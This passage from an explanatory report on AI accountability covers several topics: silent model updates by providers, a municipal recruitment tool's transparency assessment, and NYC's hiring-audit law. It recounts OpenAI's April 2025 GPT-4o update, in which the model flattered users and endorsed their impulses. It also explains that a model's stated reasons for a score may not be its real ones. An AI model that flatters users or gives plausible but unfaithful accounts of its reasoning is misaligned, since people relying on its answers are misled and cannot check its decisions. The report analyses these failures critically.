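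One of the eight matches an entry in Together AI's public changelog. On 29 January 2026 the company redirected requests for one Mistral model to a different, newer one. Customers who didn't read the changelog could have kept sending requests to the old name and recording it in their logs.

Neither study shows whether the changes made the answers worse. Answers can shift because of a new graphics chip as well as a new model, and some changes fix faults. The evidence does show that a customer cannot treat a model's name as proof that nothing has changed.

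### OpenAI's rollback in April 2025

On 24 and 25 April 2025, OpenAI rolled out an update to GPT-4o, then the default model in ChatGPT. The new version was sycophantic, meaning it flattered users and endorsed their doubts, anger and impulses. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) is an unusually frank account of what followed.

| Date | What OpenAI did |
|---|---|
| 24–25 April | Rolled out the update without announcing it in advance |
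| 27 April | Concluded that the model was not behaving as intended, and changed its hidden instructions late that night |
| 28 April | Began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours |
| 29 April | Published a first statement on its website |
| 2 May | Published a detailed explanation |

The date of the first statement comes from VentureBeat's *OpenAI rolls back ChatGPT's sycophancy and explains what went wrong* (2025).

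OpenAI did not announce the update because it expected the effect to be subtle, and it admits that its release notes contained too little information. Some expert testers felt that the model was slightly off, but the company launched it because formal tests looked good and a small group of trial users liked it. The change on 27 April also shows that a provider can alter a model's behaviour overnight through instructions that customers do not see.

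A sycophantic model would be a problem in the benefits case. If an official types "This looks like undeclared income to me", the model might agree instead of checking the bank statement.

### Anthropic's faults in August and September 2025

Two accidental faults affected Anthropic's models in 2025. The first lowered the quality of some answers from Claude Sonnet 4 between 5 August and 4 September, and the problem got worse from 29 August. The second affected some requests to Sonnet 4 and Haiku 3.5 between 26 August and 5 September. These dates come from a notice on Anthropic's status page, quoted on 9 September in *Anthropic status* (Willison, 2025).

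The Decoder's *Anthropic explains recent Claude quality drop* describes three causes: some requests went to the wrong servers, some answers contained odd characters or broken code, and the system too often chose lower-quality answers. It also reports that Anthropic admitted the faults went unnoticed inside the company for too long. Users began complaining in August, according to InfoQ's *Anthropic Reveals Three Infrastructure Bugs behind Claude Performance Issues* (2025).

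Anthropic updated customers through notices on its *Model output quality* (2025) page as it investigated. On 12 September it added Opus 3 to the list of affected models and said it had identified the causes. It closed the incident on 17 September and published a technical report.

The early notice referred to "a small percentage" of Sonnet 4 requests. Chauvin and colleagues (2026) note that the share peaked at 16 percent. These descriptions may be compatible, since a peak can be much higher than an average, but a vendor that sent most of its documents during the peak would have needed to know the larger figure.

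Even with the full report, an agency could not tell which of its cases to reopen. It would also need the times of the affected requests and its own log to match them against.

The two incidents call for different kinds of notice. OpenAI knew about its update beforehand and could have warned customers. A promise to announce updates would not have helped Anthropic's customers, because Anthropic had not found the fault. They needed better monitoring and a prompt report. In both cases, the provider's own tests missed the problem, which is a good reason for customers to run tests on their own documents.

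### One model, two sets of safeguards

The same model may also behave differently depending on how a customer reaches it. In November 2026, NPR reported on a test of seven chatbots' answers to questions about voting (*AI chatbots are becoming political advisers*). About one in three of Claude's answers was wrong or out of date. Anthropic said some of Claude's safeguards may have been inactive because part of the test used its developer interface. The nonprofit behind the test said it got comparable results on the website.

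The test therefore does not show whether the difference in safeguards affected the answers. But Anthropic's explanation matters to the benefits vendor because the vendor builds its product on a developer interface. The vendor should not assume that a protection on a provider's website also works in its own product, and it should ask the provider for a list of what the vendor must add.

### Detecting a small rise in errors

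Customers can run their own tests, but small changes are hard to detect. If the benefits product misreads 2 percent of the 10,000 documents it processes each month, an update that raises the rate to 3 percent would add 100 errors a month. Those errors could lead to dozens of wrong refusals.

To find the rise, the agency needs labelled cases, which are documents for which a person has established the right answer. A common standard is a test with 80 percent power at the 5 percent level. It would detect a real rise of this size four times out of five, and would raise a false alarm one time in 20 if nothing had changed. The number of labelled cases for each version is roughly:

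(1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.02 × 0.98 + 0.03 × 0.97) ÷ 0.01² ≈ 3,800

The figures 1.96 and 0.84 correspond to the 5 percent significance level and 80 percent power. The middle part reflects how much the two error rates vary by chance, and 0.01 is the difference between them. The agency needs about 7,600 labelled cases in total, or 380 hours of work at three minutes each.

Few agencies check that many documents. The next table is for an agency that already has enough labelled cases from the old version and checks a fixed number from the new one each month.

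| Documents checked per month | Months to reach 3,800 | Extra errors by then |
|---|---|---|
| 200 | 19 | 1,900 |
| 500 | 7.6 | 760 |
| 1,000 | 3.8 | 380 |
| 3,800 | 1 | 100 |

Large increases in errors are much easier to detect. If the error rate jumped from 2 to 10 percent, about 140 cases from each version would be enough to detect the change. Routine checks therefore protect an agency fairly well against a large decline in performance but poorly against a slight one.

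The calculation also assumes that the agency knows when the update happened. If it guesses the wrong date, and the old version processed half of the "new" documents, the error rate in that group will be only 2.5 percent, and the agency will need about 13,800 cases in each group.

With advance notice, the agency can run the same labelled documents through both versions, so it needs far fewer of them to detect a rise in errors. Most documents will get the same result from both versions, and only the others affect the comparison. Suppose 1.5 percent of all the documents go from right to wrong under the new version, and 0.5 percent go from wrong to right. The error rate still rises by one percentage point, but the agency can detect this with about 1,600 labelled documents instead of 7,600, and can do so before using the new version on applicants' letters.

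An agency that isn't told when a model changes can use a change detector as a partial substitute. Chauvin and colleagues put the average cost of hourly checks with their text-only method at $0.52 per endpoint per year, on relatively cheap endpoints. Once the detector gives the date of a change, the agency can rerun old documents and compare the results with those in its log, but the new version is already in use by then.

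### What providers say about changes

In its May 2025 account, OpenAI promised to announce updates to the models in ChatGPT, "subtle" or not, and to explain their known limitations. The promise concerns ChatGPT, so a vendor that uses the developer interface should ask whether it gets the same notice. OpenAI has also long offered developers dated versions of its models, including the two that Chen and colleagues compared.

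Anthropic says it never reduces a model's quality "due to demand, time of day, or server load" (quoted by Willison in *Anthropic*). This rules out one reason for an unannounced change, but customers have no simple way to verify the claim, which does not cover faults or ordinary updates.

Together AI's changelog is more specific, since it names the old and the new model. But redirecting the old name to the new model is a risky way to retire a model, because the customer's software keeps working and nobody has reason to look for a problem. If the old name returned an error message instead, the vendor would notice within minutes. The error would interrupt the service, but for decisions about benefits, a short interruption is usually better than an untested replacement.

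A dated model version is the best protection against unwanted updates, but providers eventually retire old models. A customer should find out the retirement date and the length of notice before building on a version. It should also ask whether the filters, hidden instructions and hardware stay fixed along with the model.

### Should providers announce every change?

Chauvin and colleagues (2025) argue that providers should disclose any systematic change that affects outputs, because even a small one can undermine research and software that depend on the model. *Risk-based test framework for LLM features in regulated software* (2026) warns that in regulated products, an update can invalidate earlier test results and may require a company to reassess its product or even notify a regulator.

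There are reasonable objections. A large provider may adjust its servers every day, and customers would soon ignore a daily notice. Announcing a security fix in advance could reveal the weakness to attackers. Customers who stay on an old version to avoid surprises also miss improvements, such as GPT-3.5's better results on prime numbers in June 2023.

These objections are more about when to notify customers and in how much detail than about whether to notify them. A provider can announce a new model weeks ahead, report a security fix afterwards and list minor server changes in a changelog that customers can check when something looks wrong. Colorado's new law takes a similar approach by requiring developers to tell deployers about important changes within a reasonable time.

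Customers can also cause changes. A vendor may rewrite its instructions to the model or add documents for the model to consult, and either can raise the error rate as much as an update can. The vendor should give the agency the same notice of these changes that it expects from its provider.

### What to put in the contract

The evidence suggests that a customer of a hosted service should ask for:

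- a dated version, and a record of which version produced each answer
- advance notice of planned changes, with a period when both versions are available
- the retirement date, and an error message instead of a silent redirect
- prompt notice of faults, with the times of the affected requests
- a description of the filters and of any routing to other models or companies
- how long the provider keeps documents, and who can read them.

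The period when both versions are available is probably the most valuable to the benefits agency, because it makes the smaller test possible. Two weeks would be too short if officials need a month to label 1,600 documents.

A small vendor may lack the bargaining power to get all of this from a large model developer. It can still choose a provider that offers dated versions, run a change detector and keep a set of labelled documents ready. NIST also advises organisations to consider backups for vital outside systems. The backup could be a second model that the vendor has already tested, or enough trained officials to read the documents themselves for a few weeks.

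## A municipality's recruitment tool and who needs to know what

A buyer has the most leverage before it signs a contract, so that is the best time to find out who will be able to get their questions about a product answered. *Transparency as Answerability* (Brännström, Xanthopoulou and Jiang, 2026) describes an assessment that a municipality commissioned before adopting an AI recruitment tool. The tool interviews job applicants by chat, scores their answers and gives recruiters a ranked list. Like the benefits agency, the municipality would be using a company's product to help make decisions about people who have no say in choosing it. The provider accepts that the tool is high-risk under the EU AI Act.

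### Transparent to whom?

The paper's central idea is that a system is transparent only in relation to a particular person, to the extent that it provides the answers that person needs. An applicant needs to know why they were rejected, while a human resources (HR) manager needs to know whether the process treated everyone alike, and the same tool may provide one of these answers but not the other. NIST also tailors information to the reader's role, but Brännström and colleagues offer a way to check whether the information exists and reaches that reader.

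They borrow their treatment of questions from inquisitive semantics, a branch of logic that defines a question by the information that would settle it. The main terms are:

- **Information network:** a map of a decision process. It has sites, which hold information, and channels, which turn the information at some sites into information at others.
- **Refinement:** a more detailed map of the same process, such as one that splits "assessment" into an interview and scoring.
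- **Question:** a set of alternatives that a person wants to decide between.
- **Settling:** a system settles a question if it fits exactly one alternative, and partly settles it if it rules out at least one.
- **Trace:** a full record of one run through the process, such as one applicant's answers and scores.
- **Role:** a set of legitimate questions, together with what the person knows about the system's design and which records of actual cases they can see.

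Legitimate questions come from a person's rights, duties and responsibilities. A system is transparent to a role if a person in that role can answer every legitimate question about the design from what they know of it, and every legitimate question about particular cases from the records they can see. The researchers compare knowledge of the design to a manual in a drawer, and access to the records to a wall of live gauges. People need the manual to understand the gauges, but it doesn't show the current readings.

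### A small worked example

One part of the recruitment tool scores an applicant's answer. Four channels can produce the score: a set of rules, an AI component for free-text answers, another AI component for questions about competence, and a human evaluator.

Suppose an applicant asks, "Did my CV affect my score?" The answer depends on whether a map of the tool has a path from the CV to the score. It has none, so the municipality can answer no from the design alone. "How much did my CV lower my score?" has no answer, because it assumes that such a path exists. The municipality should correct that assumption instead of looking for a number.

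Suppose the applicant asks, "What scored my answer to question 7?" It could have been the rules, the free-text component, the competence component or the human evaluator. If question 7 was about competence, the tool's design rules out the first two, and only a trace of this applicant's case can show which of the other two produced the score. At the time of the assessment, recruiters could see the score for each question but could not tell what had produced it, even though that information existed elsewhere.

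An undocumented path to a result also makes the documented steps less informative. The researchers show formally that if such a path might exist, nobody should treat a documented step as the cause of the result. For example, a recruiter who sees a high competence score and a high total cannot conclude that the competence score produced the total if an undocumented adjustment might have changed it.

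### The hiring process and three ways to install the tool

The researchers based their maps on internal documents and more than ten hours of individual interviews, and checked the maps with the people involved. They interviewed recruiters, hiring managers, technical staff and the provider's representatives, but do not mention interviewing any applicants.

For senior jobs, a recruiter and a hiring manager each score applicants' CVs on a four-grade scale, using a written profile of the job's requirements. They then meet to choose a shortlist. Shortlisted applicants take a personality test and have an interview, the recruiter checks their references, and the hiring manager makes the final choice.

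The tool first removes applicants who do not meet the mandatory requirements. It then asks the rest questions from a template that the provider and the municipality write together. The template also determines how the tool scores and weights the answers. Human evaluators, rather than the AI components, score a minority of applicants.

The municipality could install the tool in three ways.

| Integration | What the tool replaces | Which applicants do the municipality's staff consider? |
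|---|---|---|
| Minimal | The application step, including the check of mandatory requirements | Everyone who meets the mandatory requirements |
| Assessment | Also the first scores from the recruiter and the hiring manager | Everyone who remains, but the selection meeting starts from the tool's ranking |
| Full | Also the selection meeting | Only those above a cut-off in the ranking |

In the assessment integration, people would no longer come to the meeting with their own opinions of the applicants. Brännström and colleagues expect this to make people more likely to accept the ranking, because accepting it takes no effort, while overruling it means reading an applicant's scores question by question. In the full integration, nobody at the municipality would look at the applicants below the cut-off.

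### What the assessment found

The researchers rated 24 questions as answerable, partly answerable or blocked. The questions belong to five roles: applicants, recruiters, hiring managers, HR managers and people who assess appeals. Before the tool was introduced, 15 of the 24 were fully answerable, some of them only with another role's help. The minimal integration changed no ratings, but in the assessment integration, 11 of those 15 were no longer fully answerable. The municipality therefore cannot tell from the tool alone whether it is transparent enough, because that depends on how the municipality integrates it.

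The table gives five of the questions.

| Question | Before the tool, and with minimal integration | Assessment integration |
|---|---|---|
| Applicant: How did the criteria affect my outcome? | Answerable by another role | Partly answerable by another role |
| Hiring manager: Can I justify this candidate over the others? | Answerable | Partly answerable |
| HR manager: Where does personal data go, and can we trace it? | Answerable | Blocked |
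| HR manager: How did we reach this decision, according to the logs? | Blocked | Partly answerable |
| Appeals assessor: Did staff follow the procedure, according to the logs? | Blocked | Partly answerable |

The tool is an improvement in the last two rows. The selection meeting left no formal record of why candidates were chosen, so an appeals assessor had little to examine even when people made the whole decision. The old process was not fully transparent either, so not every gap is due to AI.

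Two faults, the undocumented meetings and the undisclosed use of human evaluators, came up for several roles. After the assessment, the municipality introduced new logging routines, and the provider had to disclose which applicants the human evaluators had scored. These changes are the best evidence that the method is useful, because each should help several roles.

Any careful HR manager would probably have noticed that the meetings had no minutes, so the formal logic adds little there. It is more useful for finding gaps between two organisations. For example, the provider had described the human evaluators in its documentation, but recruiters could not see them on their screens.

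### What the assessment could not find

Because the assessment took place before the tool was integrated, it has no data on how recruiters would use the ranking. The prediction that they would rely on it is plausible but untested. The paper also doesn't measure whether high scores led to good hires or whether the tool put any group at a disadvantage. The researchers had no detailed map of the free-text component, only its inputs and outputs, and they suggest that a much better map might not be possible for an opaque model.

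The researchers assigned the ratings themselves and call their list of questions illustrative. They used staff members' professional responsibilities as a stand-in for legal duties, so a lawyer might add or remove questions. The method also doesn't assess whether people would understand an answer. An applicant given a page of scores might have all the information and still not know what to do with it.

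Brännström co-owns the auditing firm that carried out the assessment. According to the paper, the firm was paid for its consultancy work but not for the research. These financial ties are a reason for some caution about the claims of how well the method works, but less about the faults that the municipality and the provider later fixed.

### Who needs what, and who has it

The next table applies the OECD and NIST frameworks to the case. Brännström and colleagues do not say whether the tool is a hosted AI service, so the host in the table is an assumption. The developer is the company that provides the tool.

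| Role | Information needed | Who holds it | Lifecycle stage | OECD purpose or NIST outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Developer | How the municipality will use the ranking; later, complaints and successful appeals | Municipality | Planning, then operation | NIST MAP 1.1, MEASURE 3.3 |
| Host (assumed) | Which model version to keep available, and which records to store | Developer and municipality | Deployment | NIST MAP 4.1 |
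| Municipality | Test results, the limits of each scoring method, the role of human evaluators, later changes | Developer; host for changes to the model | Testing, then operation | NIST MAP 2.2, MEASURE 2.9, MANAGE 3.1 |
| Recruiter | What a score means, what produced it and when to disregard it | Developer, through the municipality | Deployment and operation | NIST MAP 2.2, MEASURE 2.9 |
| Applicant before the interview | That an AI system asks the questions, and who or what scores the answers | Municipality; developer for the scoring | Operation | OECD: awareness |
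| Applicant after a rejection | The criteria, the scores and the main reasons | Municipality; developer for the scoring method | Operation | OECD: understanding |
| Applicant making a challenge | The recorded answers, what produced each score and how to appeal | Municipality; developer for the source of each score | Operation | OECD: challenge; NIST MEASURE 3.3 |

The municipality depends on the developer for part of every answer in the last three rows. The developer also needs information from the municipality. In the assessment integration, people at the meeting may notice a score that is too low, but in the full integration the same error can end an application. A developer that does not know about the cut-off cannot test whether its scores are accurate enough near it.

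### One applicant from notice to challenge

Suppose the municipality had chosen the assessment integration and left both faults in place. Someone applies to run its library service, completes the chat interview, and is rejected after the selection meeting.

The municipality knows that it uses AI, but it needs information from the provider to write an accurate notice. For example, "An AI system will score your answers" would be false for the minority of applicants whom human evaluators score. The tool collects the answers first, and its AI components then score each one separately, but applicants may imagine a single AI interviewer that follows the conversation and forms an overall impression. A useful notice would therefore add, "We score each answer on its own, so mention relevant experience again where it applies."

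After the rejection, the applicant asks for an explanation. The recruiter can see that the answers on budgeting scored badly, but cannot see why or what scored them. The recruiter passes the question to the provider. If the provider has no record of how it scored that applicant, or refuses to share it, the municipality can give the applicant only the scores. If the provider rents its model from a host that has since changed it, the provider may not be able to reproduce the score either.

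The applicant then appeals. Brännström and colleagues give an example of what an appeals assessor might find. The answers to questions 3 and 4 are hostile and score zero, which makes sense, but the answers to questions 5 to 20 all get low scores even though they show a high level of competence.

The missing record matters because without it the assessor can't tell whether a human evaluator or the AI components produced the scores, and the two cases need different responses. Human evaluators take earlier answers into account, so a human may have marked down the later answers because of the hostile ones. In that case, someone else should score this applicant again. The AI components don't consider earlier answers, so if they produced the scores, the more likely cause is a fault in the scoring or the template. Such a fault could affect everyone who answered the same questions, and the municipality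 would have to check their scores too.

As in the benefits case, the municipality can still have a person make the decision again, here a recruiter who has not seen the scores. *Explaining decisions made with AI* (2021), a workbook with a case study on recruitment, lists what people should be told about such a review: whom to contact, how long it will take, what the reviewer will consider and how the reviewer will present the new decision.

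### Why a model's stated reasons may not be the real ones

The provider might offer to fill the gap by having a language model write a reason for each score. These explanations would be fluent but might not be true.

A language model writes by repeatedly predicting what text is likely to come next. When a recruiter asks why an answer scored 2 out of 5, the model produces a plausible reason for giving that answer a low score, without looking up a record of the calculation that led to the 2. The reason may be the real one, but the way the model produces it does not guarantee this.

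Asking the model for its reasons before the score helps somewhat, because the reasons then influence the score. But features of the answer that the reasons don't mention, such as clumsy grammar, can still affect the score.

Brännström and colleagues raise the same problem for explanation methods in general. An explanation may satisfy its readers without reflecting how the system reached its decision. If the system does not contain the information needed to answer a question, an explanation is at best an approximation and at worst misleading. In recruitment, a busy recruiter could copy a well-written reason into a rejection letter, and the applicant would then spend the appeal arguing against something that had no effect on the score.

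A better way to test a stated reason is to change the answer and score it again. Suppose the model explains a score of 2 by saying the applicant gave no example of leading a team. The municipality could have the tool score each of three versions of the answer ten times, because the model's output can vary. The results here are invented.

| Version of the answer | Average score out of 5 |
|---|---|
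| Original | 2.1 |
| Original with an example of leading a team | 2.2 |
| Original with the grammar corrected | 3.8 |

Adding the example barely changed the score, so its absence was probably not what kept the score low. Correcting the grammar changed the score a lot, which is a serious problem if the job does not require polished writing, because the score may then penalise people writing in a second language. One answer cannot show that the tool does this regularly, so the municipality should repeat the test with many answers. The corrections must leave the content unchanged so that the test isolates the effect of grammar.

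Such a test requires access to the scoring component and to the version that scored the applicant. Brännström and colleagues found that users of the tool had no good way to change answers and rerun them, and considered this almost as harmful as the two main faults. A municipality could make a rerun function a condition of purchase.

### What can still support a challenge

As with a benefit refusal, an applicant can challenge a rejection even if nobody can explain the model. In recruitment, the useful information includes:

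- **The job's requirements and the interview template.** If the requirements include managing a budget but no question asks about it, the applicant can argue that the interview did not test what the municipality said it would.
- **The applicant's answers as the tool recorded them.** A missing paragraph or a wrong language setting is easy for the applicant to recognise.
- **The score for each question and what produced it.** These let an assessor look for patterns like the one in questions 5 to 20.
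- **A record of the selection meeting.** It shows whether anyone considered more than the ranking.

An applicant who suspects discrimination also needs figures for other applicants, because one person's scores rarely show it. The municipality can publish these figures by group without revealing anyone's answers.

### New York City lets employers judge for themselves

None of this helps an applicant if the employer decides that its disclosure duties do not apply, which can easily happen under New York City's Local Law 144. Since July 2023, the law has required employers that use certain automated tools for hiring or promotion to commission an independent bias audit every year, publish a summary of the results and notify candidates.

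The law covers only tools that "substantially assist or replace" human discretion. According to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026), a tool does this when the employer relies on its output alone, gives that output more weight than any other criterion, or uses it to overrule a different conclusion.

If the municipality were in New York, the law would cover the full integration, because the ranking alone would exclude everyone below the cut-off. It might not cover the minimal integration, since a simple check of mandatory requirements may not count as an automated decision tool. Whether it covered the assessment integration would depend on how much weight the ranking carried in the selection meeting, and the main evidence of that would be the employer's own account. Applicants could face the same tool with the same faults in all three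 cases.

*Null Compliance* (2024) examined how employers used this discretion. In October and November 2023, 155 students searched employers' websites and job listings as an applicant might, for up to 30 minutes per employer.

| Employers | Number checked | Published an audit | Published a notice |
|---|---|---|---|
| With open jobs in New York City | 267 | 14 | 12 |
| Without open jobs there | 124 | 4 | 1 |
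| Total | 391 | 18 | 13 |

Only 11 employers published both documents. The study does not show that about 95 percent of employers broke the law, because an employer with no audit on its website might not use such a tool, or might have decided that its tool falls outside the law, still be looking for an auditor, or be hiding a bad result. Outsiders cannot tell whether an employer's silence is lawful, a situation the researchers call "null compliance."

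Employers' replies fit this interpretation. Of the 26 that answered the researchers' emails, 23 said the law did not apply to them, and some may well have been right. One employer said it used automated tools elsewhere but had chosen not to use them for jobs in New York City, so the law changed at least one company's behaviour.

The study's sample also leans towards professional jobs, because most of the employers had hired Cornell University graduates. The students did not submit applications, so they could not see notices that employers send only to applicants. They missed at least two audits, which the emails turned up. Still, if trained students could not find an audit in half an hour, few applicants would.

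The published audits probably make the tools look fairer than they are. Each audit reports impact ratios, which compare how often a tool selects members of different groups. If it selects 30 percent of one group and 40 percent of the most-selected group, the ratio is 0.75. A common rule of thumb in US employment law treats a ratio below 0.8 as a sign of possible discrimination. Only 9 of the 386 ratios in the study were below 0.8. But auditors in a companion study said that many tools fall below that threshold and that some clients had paid for audits and not published them.

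Employers have a reason to do this. Local Law 144 does not set a minimum ratio, but a low one could help someone sue for discrimination under another law. A fine of up to $1,500 a day may look like the smaller risk, especially if nobody is likely to impose it.

### What officials found later

In December 2025, the New York State Comptroller published an audit of the Department of Consumer and Worker Protection, the city agency that enforces the law. The Comptroller called enforcement from July 2023 to June 2025 "ineffective", according to DLA Piper. When auditors made test calls about hiring tools to the city's complaints line, three quarters of the calls never reached the agency. The agency had reviewed the published audits of 32 companies and found one problem, but the Comptroller's staff found at least 17 potential problems at the same companies.

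Timko and Schmidt report in *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements* that one test caller was told to complain to the employer that had supposedly broken the law. They work for a consultancy that advises employers on the audits the law requires and so benefits from stricter enforcement. The agency replied that it saw no evidence of widespread non-compliance and that limited resources made it rely mainly on complaints. It accepted ten of the 13 recommendations in full and one in part, but declined to study why it received so few complaints or to set up a process for finding violations without them.

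The first point in the agency's reply is weak, because having few complaints is poor evidence of compliance when applicants cannot tell whether the law covers a tool and most test calls are misdirected. Sources also disagree about the agency's powers. *Null Compliance* describes the law as giving the agency no power to investigate proactively, while Timko and Schmidt report the Comptroller's finding that the agency may do so but rarely does.

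The agency has since become more assertive. WilmerHale's *Don't Try This in New York City* (2026) reports that it has a larger budget, more staff and a new commissioner, Sam Levine, whose early priorities include algorithmic decision-making. These changes make action under Local Law 144 more likely, but they are not evidence that the agency has taken any. WilmerHale advises companies to list their automated hiring tools.

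Better enforcement would not solve the problem of scope. *Null Compliance* recommends that laws cover any system that turns applicants' data into a score or ranking, however much weight the employer claims to give the result. But employers would then lose an incentive to rely less on such tools, and some would have to audit a ranking that recruiters barely look at. A less burdensome addition would be to require every employer that uses a scoring tool to publish a short statement naming the tool and, if it believes the law does not apply, explaining why. Applicants would then know that the tool exists, and the agency would have a specific claim to check.
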